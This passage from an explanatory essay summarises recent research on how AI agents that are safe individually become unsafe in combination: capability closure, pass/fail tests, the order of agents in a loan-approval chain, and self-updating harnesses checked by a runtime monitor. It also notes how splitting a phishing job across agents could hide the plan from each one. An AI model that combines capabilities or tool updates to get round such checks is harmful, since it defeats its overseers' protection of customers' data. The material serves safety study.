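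Companies often respond to such risks by having a person check the AI's work, but that person is also a component with weaknesses. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake. People who watch an automated system without controlling it tend to lose track of what it is doing. A nurse who has to catch a chatbot's occasional bad advice about medicines may have the same difficulty.

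Many of the paper's other lessons are about organisations. When staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. No benchmark for a model would detect a company that treats bad news this way. However, the evidence for these lessons comes from a set of disasters, with no comparison group of organisations that had the same faults and avoided disaster. AI companies can use it to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how much each fault adds to the risk.

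### Two agents and one forbidden capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example depends on the model not seeing the malicious website. An AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks over many steps) might build the website as well as write the email, and could then recognise the plan. A criminal could prevent this by giving each job to a different agent.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces this problem to three capabilities. Suppose a company has one agent that can read customers' records and another that can send emails to anyone. The company wants to ensure that no agent sends a customer's records to an outsider.

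```
u₁: read customers' records ──┐
                              ├──► f: send records to an outsider
u₂: send email to anyone ─────┘
```

The two lines join because f requires both u₁ and u₂. Spera writes cl(A) for the "closure" of a set of capabilities A, which contains everything in A and everything that someone holding A could reach by applying the rules as often as necessary. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here

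cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent is therefore safe alone, but the two are unsafe together. This could not happen if every rule had only one prerequisite, because anything the pair could reach would trace back to a single capability, and an agent with that capability could have reached it alone.

Spera concludes that checking components separately and then combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully engineers design the components. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical idea is not new. Security specialists have studied attackers who combine harmless permissions for decades, and McCullough's two machines, which leaked secrets only when combined, are a similar example for secrecy.

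The conclusion is also too broad. The theorem shows that knowing each agent is safe alone is not enough to infer that the pair is safe, but fuller information about each agent can be enough, and two of Spera's other theorems show how. Removing capabilities from a safe set leaves it safe. Every unsafe set therefore contains at least one minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are {f} and {u₁, u₂}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

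Suppliers can therefore provide lists of capabilities instead of verdicts. If A and B are the two agents' lists, then

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(cl(A) ∪ cl(B)).

The capabilities the pair can reach follow from those each agent can reach and the rules for combining them. The list of reachable capabilities is therefore compositional in Reich's sense, like the heaters' maximum currents, but safety is not compositional in either case. The list is also quick to calculate, because the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of capabilities and the total length of the rules.

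The company could also restrict what each agent can access. Suppose each of two agents may have access to records, access to email or neither. This gives nine possible assignments. Two are unsafe, because one agent has records and the other has email, and seven are safe. If the company bans email for both agents, four assignments remain, all of them safe, and an inspector can check each agent separately. The ban also rules out three safe assignments, such as giving both agents email. No other pair of independent limits that guarantees safety allows more than four assignments.

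The company could instead keep the agents apart. Spera's calculation assumes that a group can use all of its members' capabilities. If the agent with records cannot pass anything to the agent with email, that assumption is false and the pair may be safe. This is partitioning again, and it works only if the company finds every connection. For example, the agent with records might also be able to create calendar invitations, which the calendar program then emails to the guests. If nobody told the calculation that invitations are emailed, it would wrongly approve even the agent with records alone. It is hard to list everything a general-purpose model can do with a set of tools.

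Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that about 43% contained at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities together. For example, booking a flight might require both a price and a visa check. In the larger collection, software identified these steps and people checked a 10% sample. The figure counts ordinary dependencies and does not measure how often combining tools causes harm, but it suggests that a safety analysis that follows one capability at a time would often miss such dependencies.

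### Why a pass mark is not enough

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that if a test only passes or fails each agent individually, it cannot approve every safe pair of agents and reject every unsafe one, however elaborate it is. The proof needs only two agents that each send a number and two that each run a dangerous program only if they receive a particular number.

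| | Receiver 1, which acts on "1" | Receiver 2, which acts on "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1, which sends "1" | unsafe | safe |
| Sender 2, which sends "2" | safe | unsafe |

Suppose an inspector approves a pair whenever both agents have passed. Sender 1 is safe with Receiver 2, and Sender 2 is safe with Receiver 1, so all four agents must pass. But then the inspector also has to approve Sender 1 with Receiver 1, which is unsafe.

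Independent limits on the two heaters failed because of the same exchange. The inspector can avoid every unsafe pair by failing both receivers, but this also rejects two safe pairs. A better solution is to record each agent's number and whether it sends or receives. The rule "never connect a sender to a receiver with the same number" then correctly classifies all four pairs in the table. The proposition therefore supports giving agents contracts, which contain more information than a pass mark.

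### The same agents in a different order

Listing what each agent can do may not be enough to predict what a group of them will do. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the agents the same and changed only the connections between them.

Four copies of the same model, each with fixed instructions, played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. These agents had to approve or refuse 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. In one arrangement, the agents worked in a chain. Each agent read the application and all the earlier agents' opinions, and the last agent made the decision. Four agents can form a chain in 24 orders.

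With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order, a difference of 59 percentage points, or about 3,400 applicants. The difference was 21.7 points for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and 21.2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, which the researchers tested with only eight orders. Approval was generally lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Language models are partly random, but with this many applications, chance would normally change the rate by only about one point.

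With the larger models, agents in a chain agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. With the small model, agreement was about 90%, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. The larger models' later agents were probably following the earlier ones, which economists call an information cascade. If they had reached the same conclusions independently, the order would hardly have mattered, but it changed approvals by more than 20 points.

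Even the wording of an opinion could affect the outcome. When an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", a risk manager later in the chain often treated the phrase as a warning. Such phrases raised the refusal rate by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same data. A contract that specified only whether each agent approves or refuses would leave out the effect of wording.

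In the other arrangement, the four agents decided without seeing one another's opinions, and a fifth copy of the model acted as judge and combined their answers. This removed the effect of order, but with the small model, the judge approved 98.3% of all applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. A common measure of fairness compares approval rates between groups. When a system refuses only 1.7% of applicants, the approval rates of two equally large groups can differ by at most 3.4 points. The system therefore looks fair on this measure, but mainly because it has almost stopped assessing risk, which was its purpose.

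The paper's full title includes the claim that safety and fairness do not depend on "model scale or alignment", but its results contradict the part about scale. With Llama 70B as the judge, approval rose from 75% for applicants with low credit scores to 90% for those with high scores, so the larger model still distinguished between them. The paper argues that larger models make the effect of order stronger, but the effect was almost two-thirds smaller with the 70B model than with the 3B model.

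The experiment shows that a system's safety depends on how its models are connected as well as on the models themselves. A bank that tested its agents in one order would have to test them again before changing the order. It is less clear how much the connections matter in current systems, because the results cover one invented task and three models from 2024.

### Changes that pass their own tests

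An agent's set-up can also change during use. The software around a model, called a harness, includes the agent's memory, standing instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents now update these themselves after completing tasks, and developers may test each update before keeping it. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether updates that pass testing separately can be unsafe together.

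They illustrate the problem with a rule that members of an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, but together they do, even if nobody decided that he should. This has the same structure as Spera's three capabilities.

The experiments used agents built on the model Qwen3-32B. For each pair of updates, the researchers gave the agent the same task four times: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates, and both safe and useful with each one alone. The updates came from existing methods for self-improving agents and were not designed as attacks.

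In AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in simulated settings, the researchers used only the banking environment, where 22 of 157 eligible pairs of updates were unsafe together. The figures were 2 of 11 in Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 in Agent Security Bench. The researchers also found sets of three updates that were safe individually and in every pair but unsafe when all three were active. They found 15 such sets among 138 eligible ones in AgentDojo and 3 among 578 in Agent Security Bench. An engineer who examined interactions only two at a time would miss these.

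These figures are not estimates of how often such failures occur in real products. All the banking tasks were variations on one refund calculation, and the updates came from a pool of one memory, nine sets of instructions and one tool. A single bad combination could therefore account for several of the 22 failures.

Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has ten possible memories, ten sets of instructions and ten tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three in which each component is of a different kind. Adding one more tool creates 120 more combinations. Testing the whole harness after each update takes less work, but it covers only the combinations that become active during the test.

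### Checking combinations as they occur

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that runs alongside the agent. It keeps a list of combinations of memories, instructions and tools that might affect one another. When an update arrives, the monitor looks for new combinations involving it, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. Once everything in a listed combination is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

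The researchers compared this with testing the whole harness after each update and with checking every action. The table shows how many unsafe pairs each method failed to stop.

| Method | AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (11 pairs) | Agent Security Bench (1,243 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Test the whole harness after each update | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
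| Check only listed combinations | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor was almost as effective as checking every action, although it checked only 20% to 34% of them. It added about 20 to 33 seconds to each task, while checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds. Agents completed about as many tasks with the monitor (59.2% in AgentDojo) as they did when every action was checked (58.6%).

This is good evidence that a system can combine AI components that change and still avoid most of the known failures. But the monitor judged whether an action was unsafe using the same criteria that the benchmark used to score the agents, and a real product does not come with ready-made criteria. The experiment therefore tested whether the monitor checks at the right times, but not how well it would recognise a violation that nobody had defined in advance.

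In 2025, Nenchev and colleagues proved two car controllers safe. This comes closer to composition that engineers can prove safe before deployment, but both controllers were conventional programs. A language model that can take almost any text as input and use dozens of tools would be much harder to check this way.

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on a tool instead of the model for the guarantee. In the example with Bob, the payment tool could refuse every request unless a person had specifically approved that user for that account. No combination of memories and instructions would then give Bob access, as long as the agent could not change the approvals or make payments some other way. Like a safety kernel, the tool can enforce only prohibitions, and it could not stop a harmful payment from Bob to someone else once a person had approved him for the account.
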